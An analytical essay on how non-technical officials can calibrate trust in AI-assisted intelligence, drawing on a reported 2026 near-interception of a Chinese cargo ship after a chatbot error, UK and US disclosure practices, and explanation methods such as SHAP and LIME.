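# Building trust in algorithmic intelligence analysis among non-technical decision-makers

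## How AI-based analysis reaches a decision-maker, and what it means to trust it

AI-enriched intelligence is intelligence that machine learning or generative AI helped to produce. Examples include a satellite image on which software has marked the vehicles, a batch of intercepted messages that software has translated and ranked, and a written assessment that a chatbot drafted. The decision-makers who act on it are ministers, senior officials and military commanders, and few of them have technical training. They cannot inspect the software and would probably learn little if they could. They still have to decide how far to rely on its results, sometimes when a mistake could cost lives. Researchers who study how people work with machines have examined a similar problem for decades, but mostly for the operators of automated equipment. Ministers and generals are further from the machine, usually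 with an analyst, a written report and a chain of command in between.

### The Chinese cargo ship

In spring 2026, during the US war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated in the US military claiming that a Chinese cargo ship in Middle Eastern waters was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The military accepted the report as accurate and planned to intercept the ship. Lillis and Cohen (2026) reported the incident for CNN that September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.

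*AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) gives the fullest summary of what CNN's sources described. An analyst at US Special Operations Command asked a chatbot a question, using intelligence about a Chinese ship's manifest (its cargo list). The chatbot combined open-source information with classified signals intelligence, such as intercepted communications, and wrongly identified the cargo as nuclear weapons components. The analyst did not catch the error and used AI again to turn the findings into a standard intelligence report. Armed personnel were preparing to board and aircraft were already in the air when officials looked more closely at the underlying intelligence, discovered the chatbot's role and stopped the operation.

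This account rests on four unnamed CNN sources, who do not all vouch for every detail. In the CNN passages quoted in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026), two of the four describe the boarding party, and one of those two and a third person describe the aircraft. The phrases "entirely false" and "almost started a war" come from a single source. The Pentagon did not respond to CNN, and US Central Command, which is responsible for American forces in the region, did not immediately respond to the news agency AFP, whose report ran as The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying. Later retellings add no new witnesses, so together they count as one plausible but unconfirmed account. The sources also told CNN that comparable errors had happened before, according to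 The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*, so this episode may be unusual mainly for how far it went.

### From the request to the decision

Intelligence work runs roughly from tasking through collection, analysis and reporting to a decision. Tasking is the request. For example, a commander wants to know whether weapons material is moving by sea, and an agency works out what to look for. Collection gathers intercepts, satellite images, shipping records and public information. It brings in far more than any staff can read, which is one of the main reasons for using software. Stracuzzi and Speed (2020), in *Research Needs for Trusted Analytics in National Security Settings*, a presentation from the US weapons laboratory Sandia, list the pressures as too much data from too many sources, too little time, and the biases and mistakes of human readers.

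Some of the software sorts material before an analyst sees it. The US military's Maven Smart System, which Palantir supplies, includes models that detect objects in geospatial intelligence, such as overhead images. It also cross-references open and closed sources to identify potential targets (Defense One, 2026). If the software passes over an item, that item may never reach a person, and nobody further along the chain will know that it was missed.

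Analysis is the step of working out what the material means. Traditionally, an all-source analyst combines all the available intelligence into one judgement and keeps track of which source supports each claim. The ship case went wrong at this step. *AI hallucination of Chinese nuclear components almost led to US military attack* (Orland, 2026) quotes CNN as saying that the chatbot "fused together" open-source and secret intelligence. When a paragraph blends an intercept with something from the open web and doesn't record which source supports each claim, a reader can't tell which of the two supports the claim about nuclear components, or whether either does.

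Reporting puts the judgement into a format its readers know. That format used to be a fair sign of quality, because producing it took a trained person, who had presumably read the material. A language model can easily produce the same format, whatever the quality of the contents. The analyst's second use of AI arguably did as much harm as the first, because someone more senior might have recognised a chatbot's raw answer and questioned it. The commanders instead received a report "formatted like any other", as The Maritime Executive put it.

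When making the decision, the commander sees a judgement, the name of the office that sent it, and perhaps some words about likelihood and sources. The commander doesn't see the question the analyst typed, the AI's answer, the records behind it, or whether a second person ever compared the answer with those records. In this case, officials had to dig to learn that AI had been used at all. They also had no common rule for what checking to expect. US officials told CNN that different parts of the government use different tools under different orders and safety standards, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information*. Schuler adds that no single standard exists for verifying what AI generates.

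### Flags and paragraphs

Maven's object detectors and the analyst's chatbot are different kinds of system and fail in different ways. An object detector is a classifier, which assigns items to categories. From a piece of an image, it computes a label, such as "vehicle", and a score. Its operators choose a threshold, and the system flags anything that scores above it. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but makes the system miss more. Testers can count both kinds of error if they have images for which they already know the right answers. Stracuzzi and Speed compare such systems to a coronavirus test, which gives a plain positive or negative but has error rates that are complicated and hard to estimate. The doctor still has to weigh the result against the patient's symptoms, history and exposure.

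A language model, the kind of system inside a chatbot, produces text by repeatedly predicting what should come next, rather than choosing from a fixed list of answers. A single page of its output may contain thirty separate claims. Some may repeat a source correctly, some may be reasonable inferences, and some may be inventions (usually called "hallucinations"), all written in the same even tone. Newer models invent less, but Orland points to researchers who suspect that nobody can eliminate the problem entirely. Language models are also harder to test, because their measured accuracy depends heavily on which questions the testers ask, and checking whether a page is right means checking each of its claims.

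Classifiers and language models overlap in practice. An analyst can use a language model as a classifier by asking it for a yes or a no, and an agency can have a language model write up a classifier's flags. For a decision-maker, the difference is whether the output arrives as a flag or as prose. Someone who receives a flag has an obvious reason to ask how often such flags are right. A fluent paragraph about the contents of a ship's hold looks like finished analysis, so the reader has much less reason to ask anything.

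### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

In everyday speech, "trust" covers both a state of mind and the conduct that goes with it. The research literature separates the two, though not always consistently. Some of its vocabulary comes from Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley's 1997 article *Humans and Automation: Use, Misuse, Disuse, Abuse*, which used "misuse" for depending on automation where its assumptions do not hold and "disuse" for rejecting automation that could have helped. In *Trust in Automation* (2004), Lee and See treated both as forms of inappropriate reliance and asked how trust contributes to them. They argued that trust guides reliance when complexity and unforeseen situations make it impractical to understand the automation completely. A minister reading a briefing paper is in much the same position.

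Trust is a person's willingness to depend on a system or source when being wrong would have serious consequences. Trustworthiness is a property of the system, the degree to which people ought to depend on it. Reliance is what a person does with an output, such as following it, rejecting it or sending it back for more work, regardless of how they feel about it. Lee and See note that treating reliance as a yes or no is a simplification, since it is often a matter of degree. For example, a commander who reads that a ship is carrying weapons parts can board it, shadow it, or ask a second agency to look.

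Calibrated trust rises and falls with how reliable a system is on the task at hand. *Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education* (Haritz, Krone and Liebig, 2026), following Lee and See, describes two ways trust can be miscalibrated: overtrust, where people place confidence in a system that does not warrant it, and undertrust, where they reject a system that is reliable. A chatbot may summarise a long public document very well but be very bad at working out a cargo from a manifest, so a person who trusts it equally for both tasks is misjudging at least one. Engineers also speak of system calibration, which means that a system's stated confidence matches its accuracy. For instance, its answers are right 80% of the time when it states 80% confidence. Even if a system is well calibrated in this sense, its readers may trust it far too much.

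Trust and reliance can come apart quite easily, as a little arithmetic shows. Suppose two commanders read the report on the ship and both put the probability that it is right at *p*. Let *F* be the harm of boarding an innocent ship and *M* the harm of letting a guilty one sail on. Boarding does less expected harm than holding back when

*p* × *M* > (1 − *p*) × *F*, which is the same as *p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*).

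A commander who thinks the two harms are equal has a threshold of 50%. One who fears that boarding could start a war with China, and counts *F* as nine times *M*, has a threshold of 90%. At a *p* of 70%, only the first boards, though both trust the report equally. Conversely, Stracuzzi and Speed warn that people may say they distrust a system while its output sways them.

Much of the experimental work nevertheless conflates trust with reliance. Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, observe that calibrated trust and appropriate reliance are distinct ideas, but that researchers measure them in largely the same way. In a typical experiment, researchers vary how good the AI is and record how often people go along with it. This measures reliance, and it is hard to infer trust from it. Stracuzzi and Speed explain why with their example of a doctor and a virus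 test. Suppose the doctor's diagnosis differs from the one the evidence best supports. The doctor may have given the test too much or too little weight, which would be a fault of trust. But the doctor may also have seen patients in whom symptoms and disease are related differently, misread a symptom, or weighed everything properly and then reasoned badly. An observer generally cannot tell which of these happened without knowing how the doctor weighs evidence. It is therefore safer to read most findings about "trust in AI" as findings about reliance.

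Benk and Sokol also object, more fundamentally, that calling someone's trust calibrated requires knowing how often the system is right, which presupposes that somebody knows the right answers and that everyone has agreed on the question. They borrow from decision theory a distinction between small-world problems, where the options and possible outcomes are known in advance, and large-world problems, where they are not. Their example is a hiker who asks an AI tool which of two paths is shorter. The tool's answer is correct and the hiker takes that path, but a storm breaks, there are no trees for shelter, and the hiker slips and suffers a head injury. The tool deserved trust about which path was shorter, but which path was safer mattered more.

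The ship case raises both kinds of question. What was in the hold is a small-world question with a definite answer, even though CNN could not discover it. Whether to send armed men aboard a Chinese vessel during a war with Iran is a large-world question, and even a perfectly accurate report on the cargo would not have settled it. The objection therefore counts against the idea that calibrated trust is enough for a good decision. It counts less against aiming for calibrated trust in the factual claims on which decisions rest. Benk and Sokol argue only that researchers apply calibration beyond its proper range, not that trust is irrelevant. Even for factual claims, however, the right answers may not be known, and Sandia's researchers single out the shortage of known answers as a special difficulty of national security work.

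### Four outcomes

Assuming that a decision-maker either follows or rejects an AI output, and that someone eventually learns whether the output was correct, each use has four possible outcomes.

| | Person follows the output | Person rejects the output |
|---|---|---|
| Output is right | Appropriate reliance | Disuse, including algorithm aversion |
| Output is wrong | Misuse, including automation bias | Appropriate rejection |

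Automation bias is following a machine's output when it is wrong, or missing a problem because the machine raised no alarm. The two belong together because "nothing to report" is also an output that a person can follow. Algorithm aversion is rejecting a machine's output when it is right or better than the alternative. Experimenters have found both tendencies, and Haritz and colleagues use the two terms simply as labels for excessive and insufficient trust.

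While the operation was under way, the ship case was an example of people following a wrong output. The closer look made it a case of appropriate rejection, just in time. Strictly speaking, the automation bias was the analyst's, because the analyst knew that the answer came from a chatbot and passed it on. The commanders did not know that AI was involved. They relied too much on a report, and on the analyst and the office behind it. A campaign to make commanders warier of AI would not have helped them that morning unless someone had also told them that the report used AI.

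The table is a limited guide to how much to trust a system, because it scores single cases, whereas "better than the alternative" describes results over the long run. If a system is right in 80 cases out of 100, someone who follows it every time gets 80 good outcomes. Someone who tries to match its accuracy by following 80 outputs and rejecting 20, choosing at random, can expect only 68, from following 64 right outputs and rejecting 4 wrong ones. Scepticism improves results only if the sceptic has some way to tell bad outputs from good ones. A person who could spot half of the wrong outputs, without rejecting any right ones, would reach 90. Calibrated trust therefore requires information about the particular case as well as a suitably moderate attitude. The commanders lacked that information until officials opened up the report.

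The four cells also differ in their consequences. Wrongly boarding a ship and wrongly letting one go cause different harm, and a service that counts its errors without weighing that harm may end up reducing the less serious kind.

### Two meanings of "building trust"

An agency that wants to build trust in its AI may want people to trust the AI more, or it may want their trust to match how reliable the AI is. These two aims coincide only when people trust the system less than it deserves.

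Developers often assume that when people do not use an analytic tool, the reason is always that they do not trust it. On this view, better results, more information about the methods or explanations of each prediction will lead to trust, then use, then benefit. Stracuzzi and Speed call this the prevailing hypothesis. They think it is wrong, and state in their presentation that "Trust is not the goal". They concede that trust matters, because people are unlikely to use tools they distrust. But a person may trust a tool inappropriately, trust it appropriately but use it badly, or use it well and still suffer bad effects, such as becoming less able to notice when it goes wrong. Stracuzzi and Speed want tools to be used appropriately and to improve mission performance.

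CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has described a similar leaning in American defence research. Researchers there have focused less on studying trust between people and machines than on technical features meant to "build trust into the system", such as transparency, explainability, reliability and robustness. CSET considers these features necessary but not sufficient for well-calibrated trust. That seems right, and the ship case suggests one reason, since the commanders never dealt with the software that contained these features.

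The ambiguity affects what an organisation counts as success. The Pentagon's strategy of January 2026 aims to put leading AI models in the hands of its three million civilian and military personnel. In June, Orland reports, a Pentagon representative told Congress that 1.5 million active personnel had used the military's generative AI tools. That total presumably counts the analyst who asked a chatbot about a manifest the same as someone who used the tools well. It indicates great progress if building trust means increasing use. But if the aim is trust that matches reliability, the number of users doesn't measure progress, and in some offices success would mean people using the tools less.

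Only the second aim is worth defending, since too much trust and too little both do harm. There are three main proposals for reaching it. The first is to tell decision-makers the limits of each result so that they can discount it themselves. The second is to build systems that explain their outputs. The third is to have decision-makers trust the analysts who use the system and the tests it has passed, instead of judging the system themselves. How well any of these works depends on whether anyone knows how reliable the analysis is, and whether decision-makers understand a statement of uncertainty as its author meant it. It also depends on whether warnings, training and experience change how far people rely on a machine, and whether people check the output when time is short, as it was with the aircraft already in the air.

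## The case for telling decision-makers the limits

Decision-makers answer for their decisions in Parliament or Congress, and sometimes before an inquiry years later. The case for telling them how AI contributed to a report, and where it may have gone wrong, starts from that responsibility. If someone leaves out a risk or cuts a caveat, decision-makers cannot weigh it or fairly answer for it.

Lord Butler's 2004 review examined the work of the Joint Intelligence Committee, the senior body that agrees intelligence assessments for British ministers. It found that several of the committee's key judgements about Iraqi weapons before the 2003 invasion did not properly reflect how limited the underlying intelligence was. Sir John Chilcot's inquiry added in 2016 that decision-makers must fully understand how robust the evidence is. *AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (Hughes, Carter and colleagues,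 2024) traces the standards that UK analysts now follow to these two investigations. At a University of Virginia conference in April 2026, the academic Amy McAuliffe called the lessons that US intelligence learned from Iraq highly relevant to AI, according to NSDPI's *Expert Panel Scrutinizes the Tradecraft Implications of AI* (2026).

The UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) includes a promise that analysts "will always communicate what doubt remains" in their key judgements. This general principle leaves open whether AI creates doubts that readers need to hear about separately, or whether the analyst can take them into account without doing so.

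In the cargo-ship example, a commander should board if the probability that the report is right is above a certain threshold. Suppose that probability is 80% when the evidence is taken at face value, but a known weakness in the software lowers it to 60%. A commander with a 50% threshold would board either way, but one with a 70% threshold would board only if nobody mentioned the weakness. An analyst who leaves it out as a technicality therefore makes the second commander's decision without knowing how much harm that commander expects from a mistake.

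An obvious reply is that the analyst can report 60% and leave the software out of it. For a single report, that serves the commander just as well. It breaks down when a decision-maker combines reports. Suppose that a ship is as likely to be guilty as innocent before any intelligence arrives, and that two agencies each report it guilty using a method that is right 80% of the time, for guilty and innocent ships alike. If the two methods err independently, the probability of guilt rises to

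0.8 × 0.8 / (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2) ≈ 94%.

If both agencies relied on the same output from the same classifier, the second report adds nothing and the probability stays at 80%. A commander with a threshold of 90% should board only if the reports are independent, and can't tell whether they are unless they disclose what they are based on. This is probably the best argument for disclosure, because it holds even when every analyst has been careful.

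*All-Source Intelligence Analysts as Confident Consumers of AI-Enabled Outputs* (2026), an essay on training analysts, gives another reason not to leave the matter entirely to specialists. They may have a financial or professional interest in the tools, and their training often focuses on making a tool work and neglects whether it suits the question.

### Sixteen officials and an invented classifier

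The Joint Intelligence Organisation (JIO), which writes all-source assessments for the Prime Minister and the National Security Council, and GCHQ, the UK's signals intelligence agency, commissioned the study by Hughes and colleagues. The researchers, from the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS) at the Alan Turing Institute, collected their evidence between June 2023 and January 2024. They reviewed earlier research, consulted a few outside experts, and held interviews and focus groups with 30 analysts, assessment staff and other officials. They then ran a tabletop exercise in which 16 senior officials from various departments and agencies talked through an imaginary crisis over election security. The officials received assessments that supposedly drew on a machine-learning classifier, but the classifier and its outputs were technically plausible inventions. The researchers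 wanted to find out how much technical detail such officials need before they will trust AI-enriched intelligence when the stakes are high.

The officials questioned the AI's output much harder than people in their position usually question other intelligence. A minority wanted to know how analysts had used the system in the past, how well it had done in evaluations and how its builders had trained it. All of them were uncomfortable with a model whose workings nobody could interpret, and they asked for corroboration from open sources or secret intelligence that a person could read and check. They considered the output useful for triggering an investigation and deciding what to collect next, but not enough on its own to justify high-stakes action.

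They also had more confidence in AI's ability to identify events than in its ability to work out causes. That seems sound, at least for classifiers. For example, software might flag groups of social media accounts that post the same text within seconds of each other. Testers can compare its flags with cases they have already investigated and count the mistakes. But the flags don't establish whether a foreign government is behind the accounts or what it hopes to achieve.

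It is reasonable to want corroboration, but Hughes and colleagues warn that checking AI outputs by hand could use up whatever time the software saved. The corroborating evidence also has to be independent. If the same software picked out the documents that appear to confirm its own flag, the officials again have two reports that rest on one classifier.

Technical knowledge varied widely among the 16 participants, and those who had it led the conversation, leaving the others out of parts of it. One participant, who admitted to knowing very little about AI, said, "I just didn't feel confident enough to make a decision." This suggests that more disclosure is not always better. Real decisions about national security also happen in meetings, and if technical detail shifts influence towards whoever understands software best, the group may hear less from people who understand the country, the law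 or the likely public reaction.

The exercise offers limited support for general conclusions. Sixteen people is a small sample, and because they sat in one room and heard each other's questions, it is closer to one observation than to sixteen. No parallel group received the same assessments with a human source in place of the classifier, so the finding about extra scrutiny relies on a comparison with what is typical, not with a measured alternative. The researchers also caution that participants may have behaved differently because they knew they were being observed. Officials who know that researchers want their reactions to AI have a reason to ask searching questions about it.

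A deeper problem is that the classifier was invented. It never processed a real case, so it had no error rate, and nobody can say whether the officials trusted it too little, too much or about right. Their scrutiny may have been good judgement or algorithm aversion. The exercise shows what officials asked for, but not whether getting it would have brought their trust closer to the system's reliability.

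The fieldwork is also nearly three years old and concerned a classifier, although chatbots were already coming into use. The Belfer Center's *Analytic Tradecraft Standards in an Age of AI* (2024) mentions a ChatGPT-style tool that the CIA's open-source branch had launched for its analysts. The officials might have questioned a chatbot's paragraph less than a classifier's flag, because it gives a reader less reason for suspicion. Finally, Hughes and colleagues studied only strategic decisions, such as those of ministers and permanent secretaries. They left out operational and tactical decisions, such as whether to stop a ship, and intelligence from allies, which ministers in London also read.

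Some of the results still hold. One meeting is enough to show that technical detail can silence people, and the officials' questions are a useful list of what a report should cover. The officials' behaviour also suggests that the American commanders might have questioned the report on the ship sooner if they had known about the chatbot.

### Layered reports, thresholds and briefings

The remedies Hughes and colleagues propose are mostly ways to give technical detail to the people who want it without losing those who don't. In a layered report, the top layer is a judgement that anyone can understand, and readers can request more information about the system's performance and limits, perhaps as a technical annex. One interviewee argued bluntly for a plain top layer, saying that a report has gone wrong if it "requires any skill and interpretation on the part of a reader".

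A layered report on the election scenario might open by judging it likely that a foreign state controls a network of accounts. It could add that this judgement depends on software that detects coordinated posting, and that without it the analysts would call foreign control only a realistic possibility. On the Probability Yardstick, the UK scale that ties such words to numbers, this is a drop from roughly 55–75% to 40–50%. The annex would give the software's error rates at the threshold the analysts used, the origin of its training data, and any important differences between that data and the accounts. Hughes and colleagues expect analysts to have access to error rates and data origins. Stating what the analysts would conclude without the software goes beyond their proposal, but it shows a minister in plain words how much the judgement depends on the software.

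The design's weakness is that officials see the annex only on request. Those most likely to open it have technical expertise and already dominated the exercise. Officials who feel they know too little to decide may also be reluctant to ask for it. So any limitation that could change the decision belongs in the top layer, and the annex should contain only the supporting material.

Annexes also take effort to write. In the year to March 2024 the JIO produced 47 Joint Intelligence Committee assessments, 22 intelligence briefs and 166 shorter "spotlights", according to the *Annual Report 2023–2025* (2025) of the Intelligence and Security Committee, the parliamentary body that oversees the UK's agencies. That is 235 documents, nearly one per working day, from an organisation of 116 people. As AI spreads into translation, search and summarising, almost all of them will involve some use of it.

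Hughes and colleagues therefore want formal guidance that sets a threshold for disclosing the use of AI, though their study does not propose one. They say that mentioning AI may complicate a report for no benefit if analysts used it only to help corroborate a source, but that the reader needs to know if an error in its output could invalidate the whole assessment. Their participants generally agreed that most final reports need say no more than that AI played a part, because the analyst remains responsible for evaluating the system and allowing for its errors.

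One possible disclosure rule comes from the essay on analysts' training, which separates AI-facilitated outputs, where software speeds up work people could in principle do themselves, from AI-generated outputs, where it finds patterns they might never have found. The essay uses the distinction to decide what analysts must learn, and argues that AI-generated outputs need closer scrutiny. But a rule that required disclosure only for AI-generated outputs would have a serious gap. A person could have read the Chinese ship's manifest and compared it with open sources, so the chatbot's work on it was arguably AI-facilitated, and the rule would not have required anyone to disclose that work in the report.

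A better test is whether the judgement would change if the AI's output were wrong. The report on the ship clearly needs a warning under this test, because the chatbot's claim was the only basis for saying there were nuclear components. The test is harder to apply to software that filters material before an analyst sees it. Hughes and colleagues worry about AI that repeatedly searches the same material and never looks elsewhere. Any judgement might change if the filter had missed a crucial message, so a strict reading would put a warning on every report, and readers would soon stop noticing it. For filters, it would make more sense to give decision-makers a periodic account of what the software screens out and how often reviewers find something important in the discarded material, and to keep warnings on individual reports for outputs that a particular judgement depends on.

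Standard wording is meant to make such warnings quick to read. The Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment (PHIA), an office within the Joint Intelligence Organisation (JIO), sets standards for JIO staff and other government analysts, over 1,700 in all. Hughes and colleagues ask PHIA to agree terms for a model's overall performance and for the uncertainty of its outputs. They also want analysts to combine several technical measures into one rating, which works only if readers understand the result.

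They also propose short, optional briefings just before meetings where a high-stakes decision rests on AI-enriched intelligence. The JIO and the National Security Secretariat, which supports the National Security Council, would organise them, using the government's network of scientific advisers. One participant in the exercise could not have made a policy decision "without prior expert discussion and assurance about the model", and the group regarded the technical expert in the room as essential. Holding the briefing beforehand lets less confident officials ask basic questions without an audience of better-informed colleagues. Making it optional weakens that advantage, because busy people skip optional meetings. It is also hard to see how such a briefing would fit into an operation with aircraft already in the air.

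Hughes and colleagues expect that the briefings may become unnecessary as decision-makers grow comfortable with AI. This part of the proposal is doubtful because comfort comes from familiarity, and people can become familiar with an unreliable system. A better reason to stop the briefings would be a record showing that decision-makers already know where a system tends to fail. The study also recommends training decision-makers, which raises separate questions about changing people's habits, and accrediting systems, which raises questions about relying on other people's tests.

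### What the UK has published since

The Alan Turing Institute published the study on 23 April 2024. In the accompanying UK government announcement, *AI will be key to future national security decision making*, Oliver Dowden, then Deputy Prime Minister, promised to "carefully consider the findings". The announcement also referred to an existing government-wide framework on generative AI.

In November 2024, the Ministry of Defence published *JSP 936 V1.1 Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), a policy on developing and using AI that has "understanding" among its principles. The document closest to what Hughes and colleagues had requested is PHIA's (2025) Common Analytical Standards, published on 24 March 2025 for the whole UK assessment community. Neither the standards nor the guidance on explaining uncertainty released the same day mentions AI.

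The general rules can still apply to AI, but how they apply depends on whether an AI output counts as a source or a method. If it is a source, analysts should tell readers when it is among the most important sources for a key judgement, and should describe the strengths and weaknesses of the evidence where appropriate. If it is a method, they should record that they used it and "may" refer to it in the report. So an analyst who thinks of a chatbot as a method could note it in the file, leave it out of the report to the minister, and still comply with the standards. A classifier's flag looks more like a source, and a drafting tool looks more like a method. The chatbot in the ship case was both, since it supplied the central claim and then helped to write it up. A short ruling from PHIA on this point would resolve much of the disclosure problem.

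A junior defence minister has cited PHIA's standards as reassurance about AI. The minister's written answer to Parliament, *Armed Forces* (Pollard, 2025), stated that assessments using AI must meet the same rigorous standards as any others. This is reassuring about sourcing and argument, but neither the answer nor the standards settle whether a reader will learn that AI was involved.

More recent guidance addresses related problems. The UK government's *AI Risk Management Toolkit*, published in September 2026, supports teams that design, buy or run AI products of any kind. UKAuthority's *New framework published for use of AI as part of investigatory powers* describes a framework for judging whether an AI model is a proportionate tool in covert investigations. None of these published documents contains the standard caveats or the disclosure threshold that Hughes and colleagues recommended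 in 2024. The agencies may have classified rules that do. Hughes and colleagues mention detailed internal policies on AI, and agencies would have good reasons not to publish them.

### "Machine-generated GEOINT"

One US agency, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), has gone further. It analyses satellite and other imagery. Breaking Defense's *‘No human hands’* reports that in 2025 NGA's director at the time, Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, announced that the agency was putting a standard template with the words "machine-generated GEOINT" (geospatial intelligence) around products that AI had made without human involvement. These products were reaching the highest levels of government, and Whitworth suggested that NGA was the first US intelligence agency to label such products routinely.

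The label includes a matrix showing whether a machine did the "exploitation" (extracting information from the image) or the dissemination (sending the product out). Software fills in these details automatically for each product. The agency would not release the template or its full wording. Whitworth justified the label by saying that commanders, the defence secretary and the president should know what they are looking at, "so that they can assess and possibly ask additional questions".

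Nothing the agency has disclosed suggests that the label includes an error rate for such products. Suppose one detector is right 95% of the time and another 60%, and a commander who knows nothing about either trusts both at 85%. The commander underrates the good detector by 10 points and overrates the poor one by 25. If the same label on both products makes the commander warier, so that trust in each falls to 70%, the commander underrates the good detector by 25 points and overrates the poor one by 10. Trust has fallen, but on average it is no closer to the products' actual reliability. The label could also raise trust among readers who admire machines.

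The label is still useful. A reader who knows that a machine made a product knows which questions to ask, which helps if somebody can answer them. In the cargo-ship case, even a bare statement that a chatbot had identified the cargo would have given the commanders grounds to delay. Labels also help the agency. If a model turns out to be faulty, staff can use the labels to find the products it affected. They can also start to calculate the error rate missing from the label by later comparing labelled products with what was really on the ground.

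Some of that information may already reach decision-makers another way. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Transforming Terrain*, the transcript of a public conversation, Whitworth explained that the Maven system gives "levels of confidence" to the officer who authorises a strike. A confidence level for a particular object is much more useful than a general notice about machines, as long as somebody has checked that the system is well calibrated.

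NGA's approach would be hard to apply to reports like the one on the Chinese ship. Whitworth described the labelled products as entirely machine-made, whereas in the ship case an analyst asked the question, accepted the answer and sent the report. Such mixed work is likely to be far more common than work with no human in it, and it is harder to label automatically. Software that produces an image report from start to finish can record its own steps, but an analyst who pastes a chatbot's answer into a document leaves no such record unless the chatbot and the reporting system share one. Disclosure then depends on the analyst's honesty and memory. The wider American rules are also unsettled. The Cipher Brief's *AI is speeding up intelligence but not the system around it* lists, among the practical problems now facing US analysts, how to source AI-assisted analysis and how much confidence to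 assign to it.

### Too much detail and too much weight

One objection to disclosure, which Hughes and colleagues raise themselves, is that senior people have little time and an account of every tool behind a report would bury the judgement. The UK's Covid-19 Inquiry heard that Boris Johnson, as Prime Minister, struggled with key terms, statistics and graphs from the government's scientists. Hughes and colleagues conclude that leaders need some technical education. The episode also suggests that even a correct caveat may fail when it matters most if it is written in technical language.

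Layered reports and a disclosure threshold are good answers to overload because most of it comes from details that don't bear on the decision. A minister deciding how to respond to election interference doesn't need to know the name of the model or the size of its training set. A sentence explaining that the software was not trained on posts in the relevant language would take a few seconds to read and might change the decision. Analysts would have to choose what to disclose in each report, and they could choose badly, but they already make such choices about human sources.

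The other objection is that detail about a named tool could lead decision-makers to give it more weight and disregard other sources, because an impressive system with a page of performance figures may look more scientific than an agent's report or a diplomat's hunch. The study offers thin evidence for this. Hughes and colleagues cite a single interview from August 2023, and the officials in their own exercise leaned the other way. Related research makes the worry more credible. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Why human expertise still matters in the age of AI certainty* describes a study, outside intelligence, of experts who used AI models to show laypeople possible futures. When the experts presented the models' results directly and without reserve, the future looked so certain that laypeople saw no further need for expert guidance. The amount of detail was one of the things that affected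 how certain the results seemed.

This objection applies to a particular style of disclosure. A report can describe what the software did, how it might be wrong and what the other sources suggest, without naming the product or showing its output as a striking graphic. It can also state what the analysts would conclude without the software, so that readers can judge how much it contributed. To test whether readers then give the software the right weight, researchers could give similar officials the same assessment with different wordings and compare their decisions. The CETaS exercise could not test this because it used one scenario and one group.

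Hughes and colleagues make the analyst responsible for allowing for the AI's errors when choosing the words of probability. This creates a further difficulty, which they do not discuss. Suppose the raw output supports a probability of 80%, and the analyst lowers it to 65% because the system often errs on such cases. A minister who reads "likely", sees that AI was involved and distrusts AI may take off another 15 points and arrive at 50%. Each correction is sensible on its own, but together they allow for the same weakness twice. A commander who did the same and had a threshold of 60% would hold back when the evidence justified acting. Standard wording could easily prevent this by telling readers that the analyst has already made the correction, for example "This probability already allows for errors in the software".

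## The case for systems that explain themselves

To calibrate their trust in a system, people need clues about the particular case as well as an average error rate. Supporters of explainable AI want the system to supply those clues with every result, so that people can see for themselves when to doubt it.

Tomsett, Preece and colleagues (2020), in *Rapid Trust Calibration through Interpretable and Uncertainty-Aware AI*, made the case for self-explaining systems in military coalitions. Coalitions form quickly, and analysts may have to use software supplied by another country without having trained on it. Conditions change during the operation, an enemy may tamper with the data, and nobody has time to label enough new examples to retrain the software. People normally learn from experience where a tool fails, but in a coalition they would have to find out almost at once.

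Tomsett and colleagues propose that the software explain what an output was based on and estimate how uncertain that output is. Uncertainty has two sources. A blurred photograph might show either of two familiar vehicles, and more training data would not settle which (aleatoric uncertainty). A photograph might also be unlike anything in the training data, in which case more data would help (epistemic uncertainty). Epistemic uncertainty matters more in a new operation because of distribution shift, meaning that the data now differ from those the system was built and tested on.

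In one example, an analyst uses software that identifies enemy vehicles from camera images. The software names a vehicle, and its explanation shows that it relied on the camouflage pattern. The analyst doubts the answer because this enemy paints the same patterns on different vehicles. Later, a vehicle appears in a pattern the enemy has just introduced. This time the software reports high epistemic uncertainty, which warns the analyst to disregard its answer. An explanation alone might have misled the analyst, because the software had no sound basis for interpreting the image.

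Tomsett and colleagues call the example "somewhat contrived", and their paper makes an argument rather than reporting an experiment. The example also depends on what the analyst already knows. A minister who saw the same highlighted patch of camouflage would have no reason to think anything was wrong.

### How software explains a classifier's score

Suppose a classifier scores ships for suspicious behaviour and gives one of them 80%. Two of the classifier's inputs are unusual for this ship: a gap in its tracking signal and a recent call at a port under surveillance. To find out how much each contributed to the score, explanation software reruns the classifier on altered versions of the case.

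| Gap in tracking signal | Call at watched port | Classifier's score |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | 10% |
| Yes | No | 30% |
| No | Yes | 20% |
| Yes | Yes | 80% |

SHAP, a method that Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee published in 2017, divides the 70-point difference between the lowest and highest scores among the inputs. It adds the inputs one at a time, in every possible order, and averages what each contributes. If the gap comes first, it adds 20 points and the port call then adds 50. If the port call comes first, it adds 10 and the gap then adds 60. The gap's average contribution is (20 + 60) / 2 = 40 points, and the port call's is (50 + 10) / 2 = 30. A real classifier may have hundreds of inputs, too many to try in every order, so the software estimates these averages.

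LIME, which Marco Tulio Ribeiro and colleagues introduced in 2016, uses a simple formula to approximate how the classifier scores cases similar to this one. It makes many altered copies of the case, records the classifier's score for each, and fits the formula to those scores, with the closest copies counting most. If the four versions in the table count equally, the best formula gives 40 points for the gap and 30 for the port call. It predicts 70% for this ship instead of 80%, and is also off by 10 points on each of the other versions. These errors arise because the formula only adds the two inputs' separate effects, while together they raise the score by more than that sum. For text, LIME makes the copies by deleting words, then highlights the words that affect the score most.

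An analyst who knows that jamming disrupts tracking signals in that strait now has a good reason to discount the gap. But the 40 points only show how much weight the classifier gave the gap. They don't show whether ships with gaps in their signals usually carry weapons, and a mistaken score gets an explanation as neat as a correct one.

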